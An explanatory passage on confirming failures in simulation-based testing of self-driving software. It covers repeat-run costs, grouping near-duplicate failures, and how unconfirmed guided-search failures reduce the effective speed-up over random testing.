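The number of extra drives needed to confirm failures depends on how many failures the search finds. If a share f of scenarios fail and each failure gets R runs in total, the number of drives is multiplied by 1 + (R − 1)f. With five runs per failure, confirmation adds 16% more drives when 4% of scenarios fail, and 240% more when 60% do. A successful guided search can therefore produce more failures than the tester has time to confirm. Many of them will be close copies, so the tester can group them and check a few from each group. In the MultiSim study,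 Sorokin and colleagues checked up to three failures from each group of similar roads, and found that checking five made little difference.

If only failures that recur in every repeat count, the tester can also stop repeating a scenario as soon as it passes. A scenario that fails half the time would then need about two repeats on average instead of four.

Confirmation also affects the value of guidance, because a guided search favors anything that worsens the score, including quirks of the simulator. If a share v₁ of the guided failures and v₀ of the random ones are confirmed, the speed-up in confirmed failures per drive is r × v₁/v₀. Suppose guidance triples the failures per drive (r = 3), but only 40% of them are confirmed, compared with 80% of those from random testing. The speed-up is then 1.5 instead of 3, and for a 60-second drive, guidance saves time only if it takes less than 30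 seconds, instead of less than 120.
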